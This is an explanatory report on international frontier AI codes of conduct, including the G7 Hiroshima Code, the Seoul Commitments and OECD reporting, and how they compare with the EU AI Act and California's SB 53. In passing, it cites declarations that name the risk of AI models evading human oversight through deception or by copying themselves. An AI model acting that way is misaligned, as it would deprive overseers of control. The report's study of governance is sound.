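# International codes of conduct for frontier AI and their relation to binding law

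## What a code of conduct is and what makes a rule binding

International codes of conduct for frontier AI are written sets of promises about how companies will build, test and release their most capable AI models. No law requires a company to accept one. Governments began collecting these promises in 2023 through the G7, a forum of seven large industrial democracies, and at a series of international summits. Lawyers call such codes "soft law", which Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, defined as instruments that set expectations but are not directly enforceable by government. The European Union and California have since passed enforceable laws covering the same models. The promises and the statutes now overlap so much that it takes some care to tell which of them a company could ignore without legal consequences.

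### Frontier models, severe risks and safety frameworks

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The company that trains it and decides on its release is its developer (EU law uses the word "provider"). Because the definition is relative, a model stops qualifying as newer ones overtake it. That is good enough for a promise, but a regulator needs a threshold it can check. The EU AI Act has its own legal category, the "model with systemic risk", which starts from the amount of computation used in training and sets a crude threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025), the code's drafters in the EU expected the strictest duties to reach 5 to 15 companies at any time, but about 33 models were already above the threshold in July 2025.

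These codes differ from general statements on AI ethics in their concern with severe risks. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the EU singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, where a model might help an attacker. They also listed "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning a model that acts against what people wanted from it. Six months later, ministers in Seoul were more specific about loss of control. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) records that they named a model's possible ability "to evade human oversight", through deception or by copying itself and adapting.

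A developer's main answer to such risks on paper is a safety framework: a published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. Most frameworks work in roughly the same way:

1. The developer describes a plausible route from its model to a catastrophe, such as a novice who uses it to make a pathogen.
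2. From that it derives a risk threshold, a stated level of capability or risk at which it must add safeguards or stop.
3. It tests the model during training and before release, and tries to draw out everything the model can do, because a half-hearted test would leave a dangerous model under the threshold.
4. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards. It might restrict access, or tighten security around the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need in order to run a copy.
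5. If the safeguards are not ready, it holds back the release or halts development.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' frameworks as they stood in December 2025. Nine had capability thresholds. One of Anthropic's, for example, was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nine frameworks had conditions for withholding a release, eight had conditions for halting development, and seven had a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities in testing. All twelve had provisions for updating the policy, so each developer could change its own commitments.

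Thresholds are the weak point, because nobody has a settled method for deciding how much risk is acceptable or for tying a given capability to a given level of risk, as the November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) acknowledged. The company that sets the threshold also usually judges whether its model has crossed it. The Oxford *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) includes a warning that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below their own thresholds. The proposed remedy is that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds and governments should be able to enforce them. Verification calls for independent evaluation, which is testing by people outside the company that built the model, and enforcement calls for law.

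### The meetings and their texts

| Meeting | Date | Host | Main text | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima Process | October 2023 | Japan, as G7 chair | International Code of Conduct for organisations developing advanced AI systems (the Hiroshima Code) | G7 governments issued it for companies to follow |
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration | States: 28 countries and the EU |
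| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Seoul Declaration; Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul Commitments) | States: 10 countries and the EU. Companies: 16 at first, later 20 |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | States and international bodies, about 60 in all |
| New Delhi | February 2026 | India | New Delhi Declaration; New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | States: 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Companies: Indian firms and global developers |

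Companies were present at the AI summits from the start. They did not join the declaration at Bletchley, but the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement from the second day, lists industry leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others beside heads of government. At Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and the companies made their own promises in a separate text. More companies could sign up to that text after the summit, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) dates the last additions to February 2025, just before the Paris summit.

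After Seoul, each declaration drew more signatories than the last, though two of the leading AI nations, the United States and the United Kingdom, refused to sign the Paris statement. Torchio and Tasin (2025), in *The Paris Summit*, found no substantial safety commitment in that statement. Both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported 88 endorsements when the text came out, and the list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92. Broad support is little evidence of a strong text, since a declaration that demands nothing of its signatories is easy to endorse.

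The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). The United Arab Emirates is due to host the following summit in 2028 (Digital Watch, *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*).

### Four kinds of text

A declaration by states expresses what governments think or intend. The Paris statement is a clear example. When EU member states approved it, the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) carried the heading "Approval of an NBI", short for non-binding instrument. The New Delhi text emphasizes the point even more, using the word "voluntary" ten times in a few pages. In most countries, even a binding agreement among states would not apply to developers until the government passed a domestic law.

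A promise by companies is more specific because it comes from the people who train the models. In the Seoul Commitments, preserved in full in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories promised to publish safety frameworks and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. They called these "voluntary commitments". Governments wrote the Hiroshima Code, but it is close to this type because it becomes a promise once a company says it will follow it. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 mixes the first two types, with governments and companies signing the same text.

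A code attached to a law is also voluntary, but the law itself is binding. The main example is the EU Code of Practice of July 2025. A developer that declines to sign it must still do everything the AI Act requires.

A statute, such as the EU AI Act or California's Senate Bill 53, applies to every developer within its scope, whether or not the developer agreed to it.

### The tests of bindingness

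Calling a text "binding" can mean several things, and for a developer's lawyers it comes down to these:

1. Legal duty. Does a law oblige the developer to do the thing, regardless of its consent?
2. Information. Can a public body make the developer hand over documents or give access to a model?
3. Penalty. Does a breach cost the developer money or market access?
4. Court. Can somebody bring the dispute before a judge whose ruling the developer must obey?

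The Seoul Commitments, taken alone, fail all of these tests. The signatories promised public transparency, but with an exception for sensitive commercial information, and each company decides what that exception covers. The AI Act passes. It creates duties for developers and gives powers to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. According to Soder and Prović, the AI Office can request information, conduct interviews, impose fines of up to 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover and, in extreme cases, call for a model's removal from the market. The Court of Justice of the European Union can review the fines.

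A text can pass one test and fail another. Many treaties create legal duties for states but give no one the power to inspect. A regulator can also have strong legal powers but lack the staff to use them. Soder and Prović thought this was the AI Office's first challenge. Prović works at the Office.

For frontier AI, the information test probably matters most. If a company skips an evaluation or weakens a safeguard, the evidence is on its own servers, and a penalty is of little use against a breach that outsiders cannot see. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report raised the same difficulty. According to CADE's summary of that edition, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, developers often keep key information proprietary.

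### How a voluntary text gains legal force

Voluntary practices can become binding, most directly when a legislature requires them. California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework of the kind that companies had been issuing by choice. The developer still writes most of the content, but if it violates its own framework, it now also breaks the law.

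A regulator can instead accept a code as proof of compliance. The statute sets a broad duty, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks, and the code lists concrete steps that would meet it. A developer that follows the steps can point to them when the regulator asks. A developer that uses another method has to show for itself that the method meets the duty, and Soder and Prović expected such companies to face closer scrutiny. Most developers therefore have a practical reason to sign, though none is legally required to.

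Contracts are a third way to make a code binding, and they need no new legislation. Marchant suggested that business partners could require certification under a code before dealing with a company, that funders could attach the same condition to grants, and that insurers could require a risk management programme before offering liability cover, as some did for nanotechnology. Governments could also set such conditions when they buy AI, a possibility Ben Dor and Coglianese discussed in "Procurement as AI Governance", a paper in Technology and Society's *Special Issue on Soft Law Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). However, ordinarily only the other party to a contract can enforce it, and a customer who badly wants the model may choose not to.

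A public promise can also expose the company that made it to legal action. Many countries forbid businesses to deceive their customers, and in the United States the Federal Trade Commission enforces such a rule. If a developer announces that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities before release, but doesn't do so, an agency could treat the announcement as deceptive. The offence would be the false statement, regardless of how dangerous the model was. Marchant counted this kind of enforcement among the ways to give soft law some force. However, it also gives companies a reason to promise less, or to word their promises too vaguely for anyone to prove them false.

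### The case for codes and the case against them

Marchant made the standard case for soft law in 2019, and it has changed little since. Technology moves faster than legislation, which is known as the pacing problem, but a code can be adopted and revised without formal rulemaking. The EU's experience partly supports this. Its code took eleven months to write, with more than 1,000 participants, whereas formal European technical standards can take years.

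*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. A detailed rule from such a regulator could easily lock in the wrong practice.

A code is also not tied to any jurisdiction, so a company anywhere can sign it. At Seoul, the Chinese developer Zhipu was among the first sixteen companies to make the commitments, even though China did not join the states' declaration. The others included firms from the United States, France, Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and no single legislature could have imposed the same duties on all of them.

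Marchant also made the case against soft law, calling it a second-best solution. Its language is often so general that nobody can measure compliance. This complaint has persisted through several rounds of drafting. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still described company safety frameworks as having "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions. But statutes can also be vague. The AI Act's drafters deliberately kept its wording broad so that it would not go out of date, and the voluntary code is more precise than the Act.

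Free riding is harder to answer. As Marchant put it, the "good guys" comply and the "bad guys" do not. A developer that delays a release to finish its tests bears the whole cost, and a rival that signed nothing can take its customers in the meantime. This pressure grows with the expense of keeping a promise, so codes are likely to work best for cheap measures and worst for costly ones, such as halting development. Most codes also have no means of countering it. Of 634 soft law programmes for AI that researchers collected, about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure delivery, according to Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*. The paper nevertheless defends soft law, arguing that codes work better when they have credible indirect enforcement and are seen as legitimate.

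The last objection is that codes delay law. Marchant warned that soft law can serve as "whitewashing", making it look as if somebody is dealing with a problem. The legal scholar Ryan Calo titled his contribution to the 2021 special issue "Artificial Intelligence and the Carousel of Soft Law". The record is mixed. In 2018 the European Commission chose guidelines over legislation, against the hopes of many members of the European Parliament, and a British House of Lords committee recommended an ethical code and advised against general AI regulation for now. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, sooner than Marchant had implied when he forecast no comprehensive regulation for some time unless a disaster forced it. Britain was still postponing its frontier AI bill in mid-2025. It is hard to tell from two cases whether the codes slowed legislation or whether governments that did not want to legislate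 found codes convenient.

Much of this dispute also conflates two separate choices: how detailed a rule should be and whether it is binding. Schuett and colleagues recommended that governments first make broad safety principles mandatory, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers apply them, and move towards detailed rules as knowledge improves. They based this partly on the assumption that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. If this approach is workable, speed and expertise are reasons for flexible law as much as for voluntary codes, and the remaining advantage of codes is their reach across borders.

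## The G7 Hiroshima code of conduct and its public reports

The G7 took about five months to write the Hiroshima Code. Its leaders started the "Hiroshima AI Process" at their summit in Japan in May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, and their digital ministers issued a first statement on 7 September. In October, the European Commission's vice-president Věra Jourová and a Japanese minister opened a consultation at an internet governance forum in Kyoto, according to EU Reporter (2023). The public had one week to respond. On 30 October, the leaders' statement (G7, 2023) welcomed eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct that expands them into more detailed advice for developers.

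Shrishak (2023), in *ICCL submission on G7 generative AI consultation*, objected on behalf of an Irish civil liberties group that people harmed by an AI system would have no regulator or court to turn to. The G7 had never planned to provide either. The first paragraph of its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* describes the code as "voluntary guidance", and the code has no signing procedure. The Commission expected to announce the first signatories "in the near future", but when the code came out, governments were still trying to persuade companies to commit and had not released a list of signatories, according to Sifted's *G7 countries agree voluntary AI code of conduct*.

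### The eleven actions

The code covers models from design through use. Its eleven actions fall into eight groups, and an outsider could check some actions much more easily than others.

| Actions | What a developer should do | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1: testing before release | Test at several points, with internal and independent testers, and fix what they find | Whether independent testers took part, if someone publishes it; not how good the internal tests were |
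| 2: monitoring afterwards | Watch for misuse, incidents and vulnerabilities; consider rewards for people who report flaws | Whether a reporting channel exists; not what the company does with the reports |
| 3, 4, 5: transparency | Publish a report on each significant release, share information on incidents, disclose risk policies | Whether the reports and policies exist; not whether they leave out an incident |
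| 6: security | Protect model weights against intruders and the company's own staff | Very little without an audit |
| 7: content marking | Watermark or label AI output where feasible, and offer tools to detect it | Most of it, by trying the product |
| 8, 9: research | Put safety research first, and build AI for problems such as climate and health | Published work; not its priority inside the company |
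| 10: standards | Help to write international technical standards and use them | Membership of standards bodies; use is harder to see |
| 11: data | Manage data quality, protect personal data and copyright | Little, since most developers keep their training data secret |

The easy checks mostly concern publication, so a developer could do well on the visible half of the code while neglecting the rest.

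Action 1 comes closest to covering the severe risks that later codes address. It lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, control of physical systems, models that copy themselves or train other models, bias, disinformation, and chain reactions that could affect a whole city. Companies commit only to "devote attention" to these risks "as appropriate". The code sets no risk thresholds and no point at which a developer must hold back a model (the Seoul Commitments added both seven months later). Its nearest equivalent is a general statement in the preamble that organisations should not develop or deploy systems that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". The G7 did not define "substantial", so each company has to decide for itself what the statement rules out.

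The code mostly uses "commit" for promises of research, collaboration and attention. It uses "should" or "are encouraged to" for nearly everything that would require a developer to spend time or money before a release.

### Bridge, complement or export

The code appeared while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, and the Commission changed how it described the relation between the two over the year.

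In spring 2023, Margrethe Vestager, who led the Commission's digital policy, was promoting a joint EU–US code of conduct, which became part of the G7 effort. The Associated Press's *U.S., Europe working on voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023) described the code as a way to bridge the gap until the EU's AI Act applied. Vestager told reporters that the Act would take effect in two and a half to three years at best, which was "obviously way too late", according to The New Daily's *‘We need to act now’* (2023). A few days later, she said that talks on the code would inform the legislation, according to Newman's *EU, US push for ‘global AI code of conduct’ by year-end* (2023).

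By October 2023 the Commission was treating the G7 principles and the AI Act as separate. When it launched its survey on the draft principles, it said they had no impact on the AI Act proposal or the negotiations over it, as Moody's reported in *EC launches survey on G7 principles on generative AI* (2023). On the day the leaders approved the code, the Commission said in *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) that the code would "complement" the binding rules "at international level". The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, also welcomed the code as "reflecting EU values".

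The official position was thus that the code was a "complement". This is compatible with Vestager's description of it as a bridge, since "complement" describes where the code would apply and "bridge" describes when. The code also calls on companies to follow its actions as a stopgap, "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". But it was never a bridge to the AI Act in particular. The Commission had a separate project for that, the AI Pact, under which companies would follow the Act's provisions before they became law.

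The evidence that the EU exported its approach through the code is weaker. Von der Leyen's remark about EU values comes closest, but the AI Act was unfinished, and the code expressly lets each jurisdiction implement the actions in its own way. Japan and the United States, both more hands-off than the EU at the time, would hardly have accepted a code without that flexibility.

A comparison with the Act as finally adopted shows where law made a difference:

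- **Testing.** Action 1 includes "independent external testing measures". Article 55 of the Act obliges the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Independent testers appear only in the Act's explanatory recitals, so the voluntary text goes further on this point.
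- **Incidents.** Under action 4, companies should "work towards" sharing information on incidents. The code gives no deadline and names no authority to receive the reports. Under Article 55 the provider must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The EU Code of Practice later turned that into 2 to 15 days depending on severity, figures that the Future of Life Institute also gives in its account of reporting rules.
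- **Security.** Action 6 is the more specific text. It covers limited access to model weights, regular reviews and a programme to detect insider threats. Article 55 requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The AI Office can enforce Article 55, unlike the G7 code. The article's wording is no stricter than the code's, and in two of these cases the G7 asked for something more concrete.

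The code also influenced the law. Recital 110 of the EU AI Act lists risks that "international approaches" had identified, and much of it repeats the Hiroshima list with light edits, including models "making copies of themselves" and a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". The recital also takes the phrase "alignment with human intent" from the Bletchley Declaration. Part of the G7 list came from voluntary promises that the White House had collected from American companies in July 2023, so those promises supplied some of the recital's language. A recital creates no duty of its own, but regulators and courts use recitals to interpret the articles.

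The code was meant to serve as an interim measure until binding law applied, but the first company reports under it did not appear until early 2025. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply that August.

### The OECD's questionnaire

The G7 promised in the code to develop "monitoring tools and mechanisms". It assigned this work to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that had published its own AI principles in 2019. After a trial in the summer of 2024, the OECD opened a reporting system on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic had agreed in advance to file reports by 15 April, according to *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears* (Hersey, 2025). All four had reports online by 18 April.

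*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the original Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) questionnaire, which had 39 questions in seven sections: identifying risks, managing them and securing information, transparency about models, governance and incidents, content marking, safety research, and benefits to society. Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI could answer if it was based in an OECD country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI, or a country that adheres to the OECD's AI recommendation. The questions follow the code's actions. For example, the first section covers actions 1, 4, 6 and 10, according to the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*.

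The procedure is simple:

1. The organisation answers every question and attests that the answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge.
2. OECD staff check that it is based in an eligible country, that no question is blank and that the links open. They do not verify the substance.
3. The OECD publishes the whole report on its website and lists the organisation under a "HAIP Brand", with its name and logo.
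4. The organisation files again within twelve months.

OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* sets out the sanctions. The OECD may remove an organisation from the brand page if it files late, ignores a request for further submissions, turns out to be ineligible, gave false information or acted in a way that does not match its report. The last ground concerns conduct, but the staff do not verify answers, so somebody else would have to find the mismatch and report it to them.

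A company that does not submit a report faces no consequence beyond being absent from the list. Being listed proves little, because the OECD warns that it does not endorse an organisation's practices or certify compliance with the code. Filing a report also does not count as compliance with other frameworks, so a developer cannot use it in place of the evidence the AI Act requires.

### One question, two answers

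The first question is how an organisation defines or classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks". In a good answer, the organisation would explain which dangers it looks for and how it decides that one is too great.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the question about how the company classifies risks in one sentence, which directs the reader to the "Risk Identification" section of the Transparency Hub on Anthropic's website. Most of its other answers are similar. The hub does answer the question, with thresholds for chemical and biological weapons production, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. But Anthropic last updated the page in July 2026, and it now draws on a compliance framework from December 2025 and a revised safety policy from February 2026, both later than the April 2025 report.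 A reader who follows the link today learns how Anthropic classified risks in mid-2026, and would need an archived copy to find out what the company was telling the G7 when it filed the report.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) includes a detailed written answer on how the company classifies risks. OpenAI explains that a model with a "High" capability score needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one with a "Critical" score needs them before further development. It classifies risks as acceptable, in need of mitigation or unacceptable, and lists eight areas of concern, including help with biological attacks and weak human oversight. Because the text is fixed, a researcher could compare it with next year's version. However, OpenAI omits the details that matter most for accountability. It refers to "defined risk thresholds" for sorting the risks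 without stating them in the answer, and gives no example of a model that crossed one.

The OECD requires only that companies fill in the box, and both did. The contrast between their answers mainly shows how little the format requires. It is a poor guide to how open the two companies are overall, because Anthropic publishes long documents elsewhere.

### What studies of the reports found

The OECD's analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025), covered the first 20 organisations. In announcing it, the OECD (2025) reported that many organisations were developing "increasingly sophisticated methods" to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing. This finding is based on the companies' own reports, which nobody had verified, so it is weak evidence of what the companies did.

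Bogen and colleagues, most of them at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, read 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. They were sympathetic to the system but found most answers high-level and hard to verify. Companies described testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results, and most did not clearly separate current practices from planned ones. These problems were partly due to the wording of the questions, many of which took the form "Does your organization do X?" and encouraged companies to answer yes.

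The reports were also hard to compare, although comparison was one of the system's stated aims. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten mixed that with details of particular models, and one focused on a model. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, according to tables compiled by Bogen and colleagues, with Anthropic's at 10 and Microsoft's at 60. The filers had little in common, and included OpenAI, Anthropic, a Korean preparatory school, the Danish company Milestone and three firms with fewer than ten employees.

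Their observation that some of the companies under the heaviest public scrutiny gave less detail than others raises a problem for the whole approach. These companies had the staff to answer in detail, but relied on links to documents whose content and timing they controlled.

Companies with strong practices should want stricter, more uniform reports, because vague ones give them no way to stand out. Companies with weak practices have reason to oppose them, and can leave because the system is voluntary. According to Bogen and colleagues, University of Tokyo researchers met this resistance when they interviewed 11 participating organisations and heard objections to their proposal to rank or score the reports.

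The better evidence for the reporting system concerns its effects inside companies. Filling in the questionnaire can make a firm assign responsibilities, gather scattered policies and notice gaps. This seems plausible, especially for smaller firms with no safety team, but the evidence comes largely from participants' own accounts, and frontier developers had already published frameworks before they filed.

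### Version 2.0 and the missing developers

On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a second version of the questionnaire in Paris, alongside a G7 ministers' meeting. According to the OECD (2026), it is simpler and more structured, and it separates model developers, application developers and deployers so that each can focus on the relevant questions. It also covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. These changes address several of the complaints about comparability but do not change verification. The OECD said its priority was to bring in more small and medium-sized firms.

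Three weeks later the G7 leaders met at Évian in France. Their texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) noted in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The OECD's work continued, and AI remained on the summit's agenda. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined a working session with the leaders, and the G7 Research Group (2026) judged the summit's digital commitments strong in substance. But the leaders produced no text asking these companies to report under the code. This matters because a code with no legal penalty depends heavily on political attention.

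In May the OECD announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete the new questionnaire. By the end of November, about 20 of them had a new report on the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page. The pledge had no fixed deadline, only a request to file by 1 September for inclusion in the next review, so more reports may follow.

The page listed 35 reports published since October 2026, compared with 25 in 2025. Sixteen organisations appear in both rounds, counting Google, whose second report is almost certainly the one listed without a name. That makes 44 organisations in total. The nine that had not reported again, including Amazon and SoftBank, were all past the twelve-month limit. Ten of the 35 reports, including one from the Paris transport operator RATP, came from France, which hosted the G7 in 2026.

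The increase in participants has therefore done little to widen coverage of frontier AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft filed in both rounds, and the Canadian developer Cohere joined in the second. Mistral, the leading French developer, pledged in May to file but had not done so by the end of November. Meta, xAI and all Chinese developers have filed nothing in either round. Developers based in China cannot file because the country meets none of the eligibility conditions, whereas the Seoul Commitments were open to the Chinese developer Zhipu.

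## The Seoul commitments and the duty to publish a safety framework

Unlike the Hiroshima Code, the Seoul Commitments of 21 May 2024 set a deadline, requiring each company to publish its safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. This made the promise unusually easy to check, because anyone could look for the framework on the company's website.

### Three outcomes and eight commitments

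The eight numbered commitments fall under three outcomes: managing risk (1 to 5), accountability (6) and transparency (7 and 8). In the copy that AGORA preserves, the companies promised to:

1. Assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Where appropriate, they should also consider results from independent evaluators and governments.
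2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how they chose them, and monitor how close each model is to crossing one.
3. Explain how they will choose and apply safeguards, such as changing a model's behaviour or securing its weights.
4. Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy it at all.
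5. Keep investing in their ability to do all this, and take account of new standards and science.
6. Keep to the first five commitments, and give named people the responsibility and resources for them.
7. Tell the public how they are carrying out the first six, with some exceptions.
8. Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", in assessing the models, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

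In a separate paragraph, the companies commit to "current best practices", including adversarial testing, protection of unreleased weights and labels for AI-generated content. Most of these repeat the Hiroshima actions.

The promises about models apply only to frontier models, so a company whose models have fallen behind the frontier could argue that it no longer has any to assess. The company would have a harder time arguing that it need not publish a safety framework, since every signatory promised to publish one.

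### The promise to stop

A Seoul threshold is the point at which a risk becomes intolerable if nobody reduces it. A company may therefore release a model that could help someone build a weapon if its safeguards bring the remaining risk below the threshold. If no safeguards can do that, the company has to stop.

The policy writer Holden Karnofsky called promises of this form "if-then commitments". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) explains that they are attractive because people can prepare for a catastrophe without first agreeing on whether it is imminent.

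Each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models breach them, with input from its home government only "as appropriate". The signatories accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but they did not commit to numerical thresholds. They can define thresholds by capability, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. They also did not explicitly promise to withdraw a released model if it turns out to exceed a threshold.

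The companies' preamble also allows their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to evolve with the science, as long as the companies publish the changes and the reasons for them. The promise to stop is in paragraph IV, so on a plain reading this clause covers it too.

The transparency promise has two exceptions. A company may withhold information if disclosing it would increase risk, which might cover a detailed account of how to get around a safeguard. It may also withhold sensitive commercial information if disclosure would do harm "disproportionate to the societal benefit". It should still share what it withholds with "trusted actors", including the government of the country where it has its headquarters, as appropriate. Britain collected these promises together with South Korea, but no signatory has its headquarters in Britain (Google DeepMind is in London, but Google signed),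 so the British government has no special claim to what the companies keep from the public.

### From warning sign to halt

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a good example of how a threshold should work. METR quotes Version 2 at length in its December 2025 comparison. For biological and chemical weapons, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI writes a threat model, an account of how an AI model could lead to severe harm, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves it.
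2. From the threat model OpenAI derives two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it gives a novice with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering or synthesis process without a human.
3. OpenAI watches for signs that its models are getting close. In early 2025, under the previous version of the framework, it reported that deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices before OpenAI added safeguards.
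4. Biologists test the model, for example by writing difficult questions and comparing its answers with those of experts. In an uplift trial, researchers measure how much better people do at a task when they have the model.
5. A model that reaches High needs suitable security controls during development, and OpenAI holds back its release until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.
6. If a Critical model's safeguards fall short, development has to halt, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

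For the High threshold, OpenAI compares the model's help with what a novice could do using the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year keeps the threshold from rising as other companies' models improve. It does not settle what counts as "meaningful" help, and two careful testers could disagree about that. OpenAI's leadership can also override the Safety Advisory Group, a power that the Future of Life Institute wants the company to remove.

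Tests may also fail to give a clear answer. According to Zhang and colleagues, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold, so it activated stronger protections. This is about as well as the mechanism can work, because the company treated its uncertainty as a reason for more caution.

### Who signed and who published

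Nine of the first sixteen signatories were American. Two were from South Korea, two from the United Arab Emirates, and one each from Canada, France and China. Four more joined on 7 February 2025: Nvidia and Magic from the United States, and MiniMax and 01.AI from China (MLex, 2025).

The table combines the signatories with the publication record in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of frameworks.

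| Publication record | First sixteen, May 2024 | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published a related document only | IBM, Samsung Electronics | None |
| Published nothing | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were well ahead of the deadline, since METR was already comparing their frameworks in August 2024. Many of the others waited until close to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that companies had announced over half of the twelve frameworks in 2025, and all twelve were in METR's comparison that March. The name of Amazon's file ends in "final-2-9", apparently for 9 February, the day before the summit opened. The xAI document in the March comparison was a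 draft, in a file dated 20 February, but xAI has since issued a full version.

Twelve companies had published a safety framework by March 2025, and METR's later list shows no additions, so any company that missed the deadline but did publish was at most a few weeks late. The more important difference is between these twelve and the eight that had not published one. Of those eight, IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but neither document is a framework for severe risks from frontier models.

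Nine days after the summit opened, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test by checking whether companies had publicly fulfilled every component of the promise. It found that ten of the first sixteen had not, including Meta and xAI, although both had produced documents.

It is also unclear whether a heavily qualified framework fulfils the promise. Meta's framework limited some security measures to what was "commercially practicable". Google warned in its framework that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. The Seoul text contains no such condition about competitors. These qualifications may honestly describe how the companies expected to behave, but they make the promise considerably weaker than the one the companies signed.

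The most recent evidence on the missing frameworks covers only Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. According to the Future of Life Institute, neither had published one as of June 2026. Mistral has also signed the EU Code of Practice, which requires signatories to give the AI Office a framework, so it may have one that only regulators can read. That would partly serve the purpose of the Seoul promise, but it would not fulfil the promise to publish.

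None of the three Chinese signatories has published a framework, although a template has been available since July 2025, when the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI released one for developers to adopt. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that mark unacceptable risk. Zhang and colleagues report that seventeen Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a separate set of domestic safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's best-known developers, never signed the Seoul text, so it does not commit them to publishing a framework.

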